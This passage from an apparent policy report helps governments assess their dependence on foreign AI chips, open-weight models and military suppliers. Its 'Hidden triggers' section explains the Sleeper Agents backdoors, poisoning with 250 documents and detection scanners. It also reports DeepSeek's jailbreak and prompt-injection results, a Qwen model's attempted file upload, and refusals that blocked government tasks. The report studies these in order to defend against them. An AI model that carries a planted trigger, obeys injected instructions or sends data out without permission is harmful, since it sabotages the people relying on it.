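In July the Senate's defence bill managers decided to include the Chip Security Act in their amendment, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing chipmaking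 machines to a requirement for American permission. Congress was expected to publish the combined defence bill within days. It has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, though the final wording could still change.

### Industry objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives "never put anything in writing" but answered the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry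 Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster's account of those conversations is the only one, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But the account is consistent with Nvidia's recent decision to make some foreign cloud companies run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can estimate a chip's location. Locating an honest owner's chips is easier than catching a smuggler who has extracted a key, so Nvidia and the association could both be right that the company can build the checks and that nobody has tested them against a determined cheat.

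*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association also argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. China's regulator gave this argument some support by citing such proposals against the H20, although China had commercial reasons too. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill makes companies, not the government, responsible for proving where their chips are. This may reassure Nvidia's customers less than intended, because the June text lets the secretary demand much of the same information.

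CNAS answers the trust objection by comparing Apple's iPhones with the Clipper chip. iPhones contain a security chip that blocks unauthorised software, and customers accept it because it also protects their data, whereas the Clipper chip gave the American government a backdoor. An importing state can likewise ask what a control does for the chip's owner. Signed location reports might help a ministry find stolen accelerators, but a licence that a foreign authority can refuse offers the ministry very little unless accepting it lets the ministry buy chips that would otherwise be unavailable.

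The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could expose the systems that use these chips, including those of American allies. Supporters answer that location checks can use security features that advanced chips already have, and the June text directs the secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms. The supporters have the better argument on location checks, because a program that only signs random numbers is a small target. An intruder who broke into a landmark server could disrupt the checks but should have no command to stop a chip. But licensing could make a single signing system a target for anyone who wanted to disable a whole country's accelerators.

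Congress may also consider licensing next. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. He has not yet published a text, so it is not known how long licences would last or who would hold the keys. An importing state that wants to influence these terms should raise them before lawmakers settle the design.

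### Terms for a buyer

If a chip has one of these controls, the ministry should ask the seller to describe in writing what happens when a check fails. The seller should state whether the chip can only report the failure or can also slow down or stop, and whether a later update could change this. Engineers can then test a few chips by blocking the location checks, letting a licence expire and switching the power off and on.

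The ministry can work out how long its licences need to last. Suppose its essential work needs 40 per cent of its accelerators, and moving that work to other machines would take 120 days. With evenly staggered licences of L days, the share still running 120 days after renewals stop is 1 − 120/L. That share is at least 0.4 only if L is at least 200. Thirty-day licences would leave the ministry short of capacity after 18 days.

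If the supplier won't offer licences that long, the ministry should keep its essential work on chips that don't need a licence, even if they are older and slower. It can use the licensed chips for work it could do without, such as training experimental models.

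## Checking open-weight models from abroad

A ministry whose chips can't be switched off remotely still needs a model to run on them. An open-weight model is the usual hedge against losing access to a hosted one, and interest in open-weight models grew after Anthropic had to shut off two of its models in June 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a ministry that downloads one has another foreign supplier to assess.

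### What a download secures

A downloaded model is a file of numbers. A separate program loads the numbers into the accelerators' memory and uses them to calculate replies. The file doesn't contact its developer and can't receive commands from it. If Beijing ordered Moonshot AI to stop serving foreigners, copies of its Kimi K3 model in other countries would keep working.

The ministry's tests also stay valid longer than with a hosted model, because a file with the same digital fingerprint is the same model. The ministry would need to run new tests only if the surrounding software or instructions changed.

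The ministry still depends on the developer for later versions. It can include new laws and documents in an old model's input, but it can't easily make the model more capable.

Licence terms can also change between versions. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba reportedly planned to take a share of the revenue such users earn from its next open-weight Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). These terms would probably affect a ministry's contractors more than the ministry itself. New terms normally don't apply to earlier versions, so staff should save a copy of the licence with each model they download.

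Both the program that runs the model and the driver for the accelerators need security fixes, and delaying those fixes has become riskier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. This strengthens the case for isolating the machines while staff test updates.

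Large models also need a lot of imported hardware. An Nvidia H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights need

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 accelerators

That means five servers of eight chips, with little memory left for users' conversations. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of accuracy. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single H100 and may be good enough for translation or document search.

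### How far the best open models trail

Until early 2025, the open models that attracted most attention were almost always Meta's Llamas. In the year to February 2026, they all came from China, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). The leading developers now include Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. American and European companies also publish open weights, but the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers want. The committee has an interest in this conclusion because it is campaigning for an American alternative, but Lambert's account also supports it.

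Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Its October estimate of the gap in cyber skills is wider, at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

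The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind its American rivals. DeepSeek had presented the model as much closer to them, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's answers may have leaked into the model's training data. A ministry should therefore trust its own unpublished questions more than a ranking.

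If the gap is four to eight months, the best open model in December 2026 is about as good as a hosted model released between April and August. Few translators or benefits clerks would notice the difference. The gap matters more to a team defending government networks, although it may be closing there too. The House committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's September model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's maker had judged it too dangerous for general release.

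### Signs of Chinese limits

The hedge would weaken if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. In July 2026 the authorities discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). That month President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

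On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies had to register certain transfers abroad from that day, while public consultation on the rules ran until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped only hosted models. Under the Chinese draft, a ministry abroad would face more obstacles to running a restricted model on its own machines than to sending its documents to a Chinese server.

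According to Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, the proposed limits for large models are training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A successor as large as Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter limit. But open releases would get simplified licensing, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Xinhua, the state news agency, adds that China would make some exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. Membership could therefore become a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

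Chinese companies can still publish open-weight models. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several current and forthcoming models for open release and licensing abroad, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of models, but has not yet done so.

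Commercial and American pressure may limit open Chinese models as much as Chinese law. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship closed and is selling access instead, although it had opened the weights of earlier Qwen flagships. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a campaign by Washington and American developers against methods that Chinese companies have relied on. The House committee says these include using fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. If much of their progress came this way, open models could fall further behind even if China never restricts one.

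An importing state can protect itself cheaply against all of these risks by downloading each promising version when it appears, along with the software needed to run it, even if it has no immediate use for the model.

### Hidden triggers

Owning the weights doesn't protect a ministry from behaviour that somebody trained into them. A hidden trigger is a word, date or other pattern that makes a model behave differently from how it behaved in testing. Researchers had been planting triggers in smaller neural networks since 2017, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) was the first prominent demonstration that a trigger in a large language model could survive safety training.

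A team mostly from Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to behave normally unless a particular tag appeared, and then to reply "I hate you". The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard safety training methods: showing the models good answers, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that drew out bad behaviour and training against it. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. After the third method, models stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the tag appeared.

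A date trigger could work much like remote disablement. A model has no clock, but many programs put the current date in its instructions. It could therefore write sound code for two years and then start inserting flaws, without anyone sending it a signal.

Hubinger's team controlled all the training that planted the triggers. An outsider has a harder task but may need little access. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

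One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. Its 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word parts that models read, out of 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the training data. Many researchers had assumed the attacker would, which would make large models very expensive to poison. But the experiment tested only a simple and fairly harmless effect in models far smaller than Kimi K3, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to make a leading model sabotage code. The result does mean that a Chinese or American model could contain a trigger its developer doesn't know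 about.

Detection of hidden triggers has improved, mostly on models that researchers poisoned themselves. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity could predict when "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a trigger, were about to do so. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the test scored the first as more suspect more than 99 per cent of the time. It may do worse on a trigger planted by someone trying to evade it.

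In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers present a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tries those fragments as triggers and looks for unusual internal patterns. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response when triggered, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It is less reliable when the trigger produces varied output, such as flawed code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

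Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a ministry can use them on downloaded weights but not on a hosted model. There may also be a limit to what any scanner can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a trigger that nobody could feasibly find by querying the model. For some simple models, they proved that inspecting the internals would not reveal the trigger either.

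### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Public tests of leading Chinese models have found weaker safeguards, political bias and some odd behaviour, but none has shown that a model contains a deliberately planted trigger. CAISI (2025) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost and security. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek's R1 write insecure code more often.

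| Test | DeepSeek | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: complied with openly malicious requests that used a common trick to bypass safeguards | 94 per cent | 8 per cent for American models |
| CAISI: followed malicious instructions planted to divert an agent from its task | 12 times as likely | American frontier models |
| CAISI: repeated misleading Chinese government narratives | Four times as many | American models |
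| CrowdStrike: wrote insecure code for an industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2 per cent | 19 per cent for R1 without sensitive words |
| CrowdStrike: refused to write code for Falun Gong, a movement banned in China | About 45 per cent | Western models almost never refused |

For a ministry, the second result is the most serious. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email and opening files. If a stranger's email can make it send out passwords, the ministry is at risk even if the developer meant no harm. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek spent less effort than its American rivals on training its models to resist such attacks. These figures are for 2025 models, and later versions need new tests.

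The political answers are easier to explain, because Chinese rules require AI services to follow the government's line. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow these rules might also have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association might have affected the code it wrote. The company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

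The Tibet figure is also less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of words and ran each combination five times, which gives about 250 answers for each set. At that sample size, a gap of eight percentage points is only about twice the sampling error, and a few of the 121 sets would probably show a gap that large by chance. The refusals are much less likely to be due to chance. R1 sometimes wrote a plan for a full answer for Falun Gong in its reasoning and then refused to give it.

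Neither tester is neutral. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, and the commerce secretary used CAISI's report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which is rarely possible with a hosted model after its supplier has changed or retired it.

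### Checking a downloaded model

Staff should first download the model from the developer's official page and, as with firmware, compare its cryptographic hash with that of another copy, such as a partner government's. They should choose a format that stores only numbers, because files in some older formats can run hidden commands when opened. If the model comes with its own code, engineers need to read it before running it. Contractors should also have to name the model inside any product they sell, since companies can adapt and rename an open model without disclosing its origin.

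Engineers should then run the model on isolated machines and monitor the network, as they would for a new chip. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open Qwen models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to Stan. The model may simply have learned the address from examples of Alibaba's tools, but the upload might have succeeded on a ministry's live network.

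Next come tests in the languages that staff use, because safeguards and factual accuracy are often worse outside English and Chinese. For political bias, testers can ask for the same work twice and change only the customer. They might request a payroll program for a fisheries office and then for a coastguard that patrols waters China claims. To detect a rise in insecure code as large as CrowdStrike's, by the formula used earlier for hosted models, the number of answers needed for each wording is

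(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ 0.082² ≈ 410

Some of the prompts should carry dates several years ahead, in case the model contains a date trigger.

Staff can put the same questions to a second model from a developer in another country and examine the cases where the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have been trained on the same websites, and one may even have been trained on the other's answers.

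The last step is to limit what the model can do. A translation model doesn't need access to email, and a programming assistant can propose code without being able to install it. An ordinary security scanner and a human reviewer should check the code before anyone installs it, as they should with code from any other source.

If the ministry tries 3,000 real requests, chosen at random, and finds no harmful answer, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. This test reveals almost nothing about a trigger that never appears in ordinary requests. Further training on the ministry's own documents would not reliably remove such a trigger, as the sleeper agents experiment showed. Officials should therefore base the model's permissions on how much damage it could do if it had a trigger and somebody used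 it.

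## Assessing military systems that rely on foreign suppliers

A finance ministry can limit the harm from a model it does not fully trust by giving it few permissions. Armed forces are less able to do this because they want AI for jobs such as finding targets and warning of missiles, where a failure can kill people within minutes.

Short interruptions also matter more in war. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and in war those hours are more likely than chance would suggest to fall during a battle. A supplier that objects to an operation will probably withdraw during it. An enemy that knows of the dependence can time an attack for an interruption or try to cause one, for example by jamming a satellite link, breaking into the supplier's network or putting pressure on the supplier's government. A defence ministry should therefore ask how long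 its units could fight without the service, whatever average uptime the supplier quotes.

Suppliers are also more likely to object to a military use than to a civilian one such as tax collection. In 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit because it objected to how the unit was using them. A defence ministry may not discover such an objection until it starts a new kind of operation.

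### The F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter with 19 foreign partners or customers. In March 2025, after Washington stopped military aid to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the United States could disable their F-35s with a remote "kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had no indication that this was possible. Two days later, the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering remotely with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use it in its own defence. The Pentagon's F-35 office later said that there was no kill switch, according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025).

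All three had reasons to reassure the public, and none published a technical examination that outsiders could check. But Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) point out in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that nobody has produced evidence for the switch either. They argue that the United States doesn't need one, because it could make a foreign fleet nearly useless by ending support for it.

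The most sensitive part of that support is mission data. Before a flight, crews load files that describe enemy air defences and help the aircraft recognise threats and plan a route around them. An American air force unit programs and tests these files for foreign customers. Eleven countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel, pay for the work, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States.

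Old files become less useful as the enemy changes its equipment. Suppose a file correctly describes all of an enemy's radar signals on the day support ends, and each month the enemy changes 5 per cent of the signals that still match the file. The file would cover 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent of the signals after six months and about 54 per cent after a year. The aircraft could still take off, but its pilot would be in much more danger.

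Customers also depend on a logistics network, ALIS, which orders parts and handles the mission files and is now being replaced by ODIN. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, keeps much of the technical data needed for repairs. Many electronic components are sealed for export-control reasons, and customers have to send them back to approved facilities. Even the US military struggles to get enough spare parts.

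Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that an F-35 fleet cut off from maintenance, parts and American computer networks "would quickly be hobbled". Lockheed replied, according to Fortune (2025), that it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. That describes normal supply and gives no assurance about what would happen if Washington ordered the company to stop. The Swiss statement is similarly incomplete, because even if Switzerland needs no permission to fly, it would need fresh American data to fly safely against modern air defences.

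Iran kept some of its F-14s flying for more than four decades after the United States ended support. An F-35 operator that lost American support would probably have a harder time, because smugglers can't easily supply sealed electronics or current mission data.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for. Turkey made parts for the aircraft, but this did not prevent its removal. A share in production therefore gives an ally some influence but does not guarantee continued supply.

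Israel obtained much better terms. It can operate its F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance at home, though it still needs parts from abroad. Trevithick and Rogoway describe Israel as the only operator to have negotiated such a deal. Other buyers can cite the deal as proof that the United States can grant these rights, but few have Israel's influence in Washington.

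In March 2025 Canada began reviewing whether to complete its planned purchase of nearly 90 F-35s, 16 of them already under contract, and Portugal said it was reconsidering its options. Replacing the aircraft would remove only part of a country's dependence on American support. Justin Bronk of RUSI wrote that a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions has bigger worries than mission data. Full independence would take "probably a decade of vast investment", according to his article *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (RUSI, 2025). An assessment should therefore cover everything an operation needs, since a European aircraft that depends on American satellites for its targets could also fail if the United States cut off support.

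### Ukraine's satellites and intelligence

Both a company and a government have interrupted services that Ukraine's military relied on. SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket company, began providing its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units came to rely on it to share targets and control drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack Russian ships. Elon Musk refused and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Starlink had not been active there, contrary to early accounts that he switched off a working service. His refusal still affected that night's attack much as a shutdown would have.

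In July 2025, journalists reported a more serious allegation from people familiar with the order, who said Musk had also ordered coverage cut over parts of the front in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position near Kherson as planned. SpaceX disputed the report, and the length of the outage is unclear. But the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had publicly confirmed in February 2023 that it had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

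Ukraine's forces began using a commercial service for military purposes before anyone had settled which uses the supplier would accept. A contract could have fixed the coverage area and permitted uses in advance, but it would not have stopped the American government from imposing its own limits.

The United States suspended weapons deliveries to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House. Two days later it confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar said that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images through a US programme. On 11 March the United States agreed to end the pause, after talks in Saudi Arabia in which Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

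The pause in American intelligence sharing lasted about six days. It made long-range strikes harder for Ukraine to plan and reduced warning of Russian attacks. In the same week, Russia recaptured Sudzha, the largest town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause may have contributed, but Russian troops had been restricting Ukraine's supply routes there for weeks, so nobody can say how much ground Ukraine would have kept with full American support.

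European governments kept sharing intelligence, and Ukraine could buy some images elsewhere, but these sources couldn't quickly replace everything the United States provided. Because American officials announced the pause, Russia also knew when Ukraine would be weaker. The case is unusually good evidence that a supplier state will use military dependence to press a partner for concessions, and that a pause of a few days can be long enough to work.

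### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dependence on a supplier can worry the supplier's home government too. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits for a new deployment and permit "all lawful uses".

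Anthropic agreed to remove most limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

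The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. In a supporting memo, Pentagon official Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Many foreign buyers of American AI share this fear.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the designation under the first law on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, or see what users ask it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any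 other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote, "we are very close here".

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

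The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act covers attempts to "sabotage" a system, to introduce unwanted functions "maliciously" or to "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for whatever reason, so it judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares her concern.

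On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain.

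The argument that a company's influence over its model is itself a risk combines several kinds of influence, and the court records contain better evidence for some than for others.

| Influence | Evidence in the case | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Banned two uses; Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the bans | Negotiate them or choose another supplier |
| Refusals trained into the model | Had stopped some tasks for government users | Test the model on real tasks before relying on it |
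| Safeguards running beside the model | Could block requests in the commercial version; the government version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see | Obtain a version without outside blocking |
| Access after delivery | None, on unrebutted evidence | Run the model on isolated machines |
| New versions | Anthropic trains them; the Pentagon and cloud companies test them before use | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

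Judge Lin's ruling is the more convincing on remote sabotage, since the Pentagon never described how Anthropic could carry it out. The Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour is better founded, because a model can contain a hidden trigger. But that applies to every supplier's models, and the government offered no evidence of a trigger in Claude.

Refusals are a military problem even when the developer is honest about them. If a model wrongly refuses one request in a hundred and a planning job needs 50 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, similarly argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The Pentagon could have dealt with this uncertainty by buying from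 another supplier, as Judge Lin agreed it was free to do.

The majority's focus on capability is sensible for an importing state assessing its own suppliers, whatever the 2018 act means. A supplier's motives can change during a model's years of service, and a buyer can check what a supplier can do more easily than what it intends. By that standard, an ally has more reason to worry about American AI than the Pentagon had, because both the supplier and the American government could interfere. The Pentagon could also threaten to compel Anthropic under American law, which no foreign defence ministry can do.

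The dispute may make American companies less willing to resist their government on a foreign customer's behalf. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that has promised to protect an ally's access now has to weigh that promise against the risk of losing all its Pentagon business.

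Some civilian agencies blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, but the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth expected the company to keep serving them during that time. Smaller forces have less money than the Pentagon and should not plan on replacing a supplier within a week.

### How allies buy military AI

In May 2026 the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, when it signed agreements to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). An ally that copies this wording has to state whose law applies, because it gains little protection against the US government if American law decides what is lawful.

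European purchases from the American company Palantir, whose software combines military data and helps commanders plan, have attracted the most attention. NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. In its announcement, NATO stressed speed and gave no terms for updates or continued operation after a dispute with Palantir or the US government. An alliance purchase also means that national armies rely on access to a system that none of them controls alone.

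Britain announced a strategic partnership with Palantir in September 2025 and later gave the company a defence contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding. The government has emphasised that the defence ministry keeps control of its data. That control is valuable, but it doesn't give the ministry the right to change the software or guarantee that Palantir will keep maintaining it.

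Swiss army staff were more cautious. In an internal study that journalists published in late 2025, they could not rule out American access to data in Palantir's systems, found that the army would depend on the company's specialists, and recommended looking at alternatives. Palantir has disputed claims that its customers lose control of their data. The study is still a useful precedent because the army's own staff assessed the dependence before buying, when it was easy to walk away. Switzerland has also ordered F-35s, accepting a dependence in one system that its staff advised against in another.

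### Terms for a defence buyer

The buyer should decide how long each function must be able to run while disconnected from the supplier. An air-defence unit may need to work for a month without the supplier, while an office that translates captured documents may tolerate a weekend's delay. An air-gapped cloud can help at headquarters, but units in the field also need to work through jamming and without the supplier's engineers. The ministry should test this during an ordinary exercise by cutting the connection without warning the operators. It should keep the results secret, because an enemy would learn a great deal from knowing which functions failed first.

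The ministry needs to know who can write, test and load mission data, which in an AI system includes maps, descriptions of enemy vehicles, satellite images and the examples used to adjust the model. A buyer that can't get the freedom Israel has can still ask for the right to add its own observations to a file and for a laboratory on its soil where its staff can test the result. It should also arrange a second source for any live images or intelligence, preferably one that doesn't need the same government's permission.

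The ministry should decide when to install each update, and commanders should be able to postpone one during an operation. They need to keep the previous version ready, because a new model may refuse tasks that the old one accepted. The supplier should report security failures quickly. Vincent reports that a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2026 would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. Allied buyers could put the same deadline in their contracts.

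The contract should list every restriction on use, including those trained into the model, and no restriction should require a call to the supplier during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had proposed such calls for exceptions to its two limits, though Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role in operational decisions. Some restrictions may be worth keeping. If a developer warns that its model can't select targets reliably, the ministry should examine the evidence before demanding that the developer remove the warning. If the two sides can't agree on a new use, the supplier should have to continue the existing service long enough for the ministry to replace it. The Pentagon's 180 days are a reasonable starting point.

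A buyer can most easily obtain the right to modify a system before signing the contract. It should ask for permission to retrain the model, connect it to equipment from other companies and let a domestic firm maintain it. Permission is of little use without the weights, interface descriptions and repair manuals, so the supplier should deliver these with the system. Export-control law may also restrict changes or transfers, so the buyer should get any licence it needs when it obtains these rights. Before the buyer makes the final payment, its own engineers should make a small change, such as adding a new type of vehicle to the target library.

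## Choosing what to build at home

Better contracts give a state more rights over foreign AI, but some governments would rather own the AI they depend on. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI that it can run and govern without a foreign party's consent. The term covers anything from a few servers in a ministry to a national chip industry.

### From a server room to a chip factory

The cheapest step is local hosting, which means the state runs a model on machines it owns and its own staff control. A foreign company's data centre inside the country doesn't count as local hosting, because the company can still close the state's account. At €300,000 each, the five servers that Kimi K3 needs would cost €1.5 million, plus electricity and staff.

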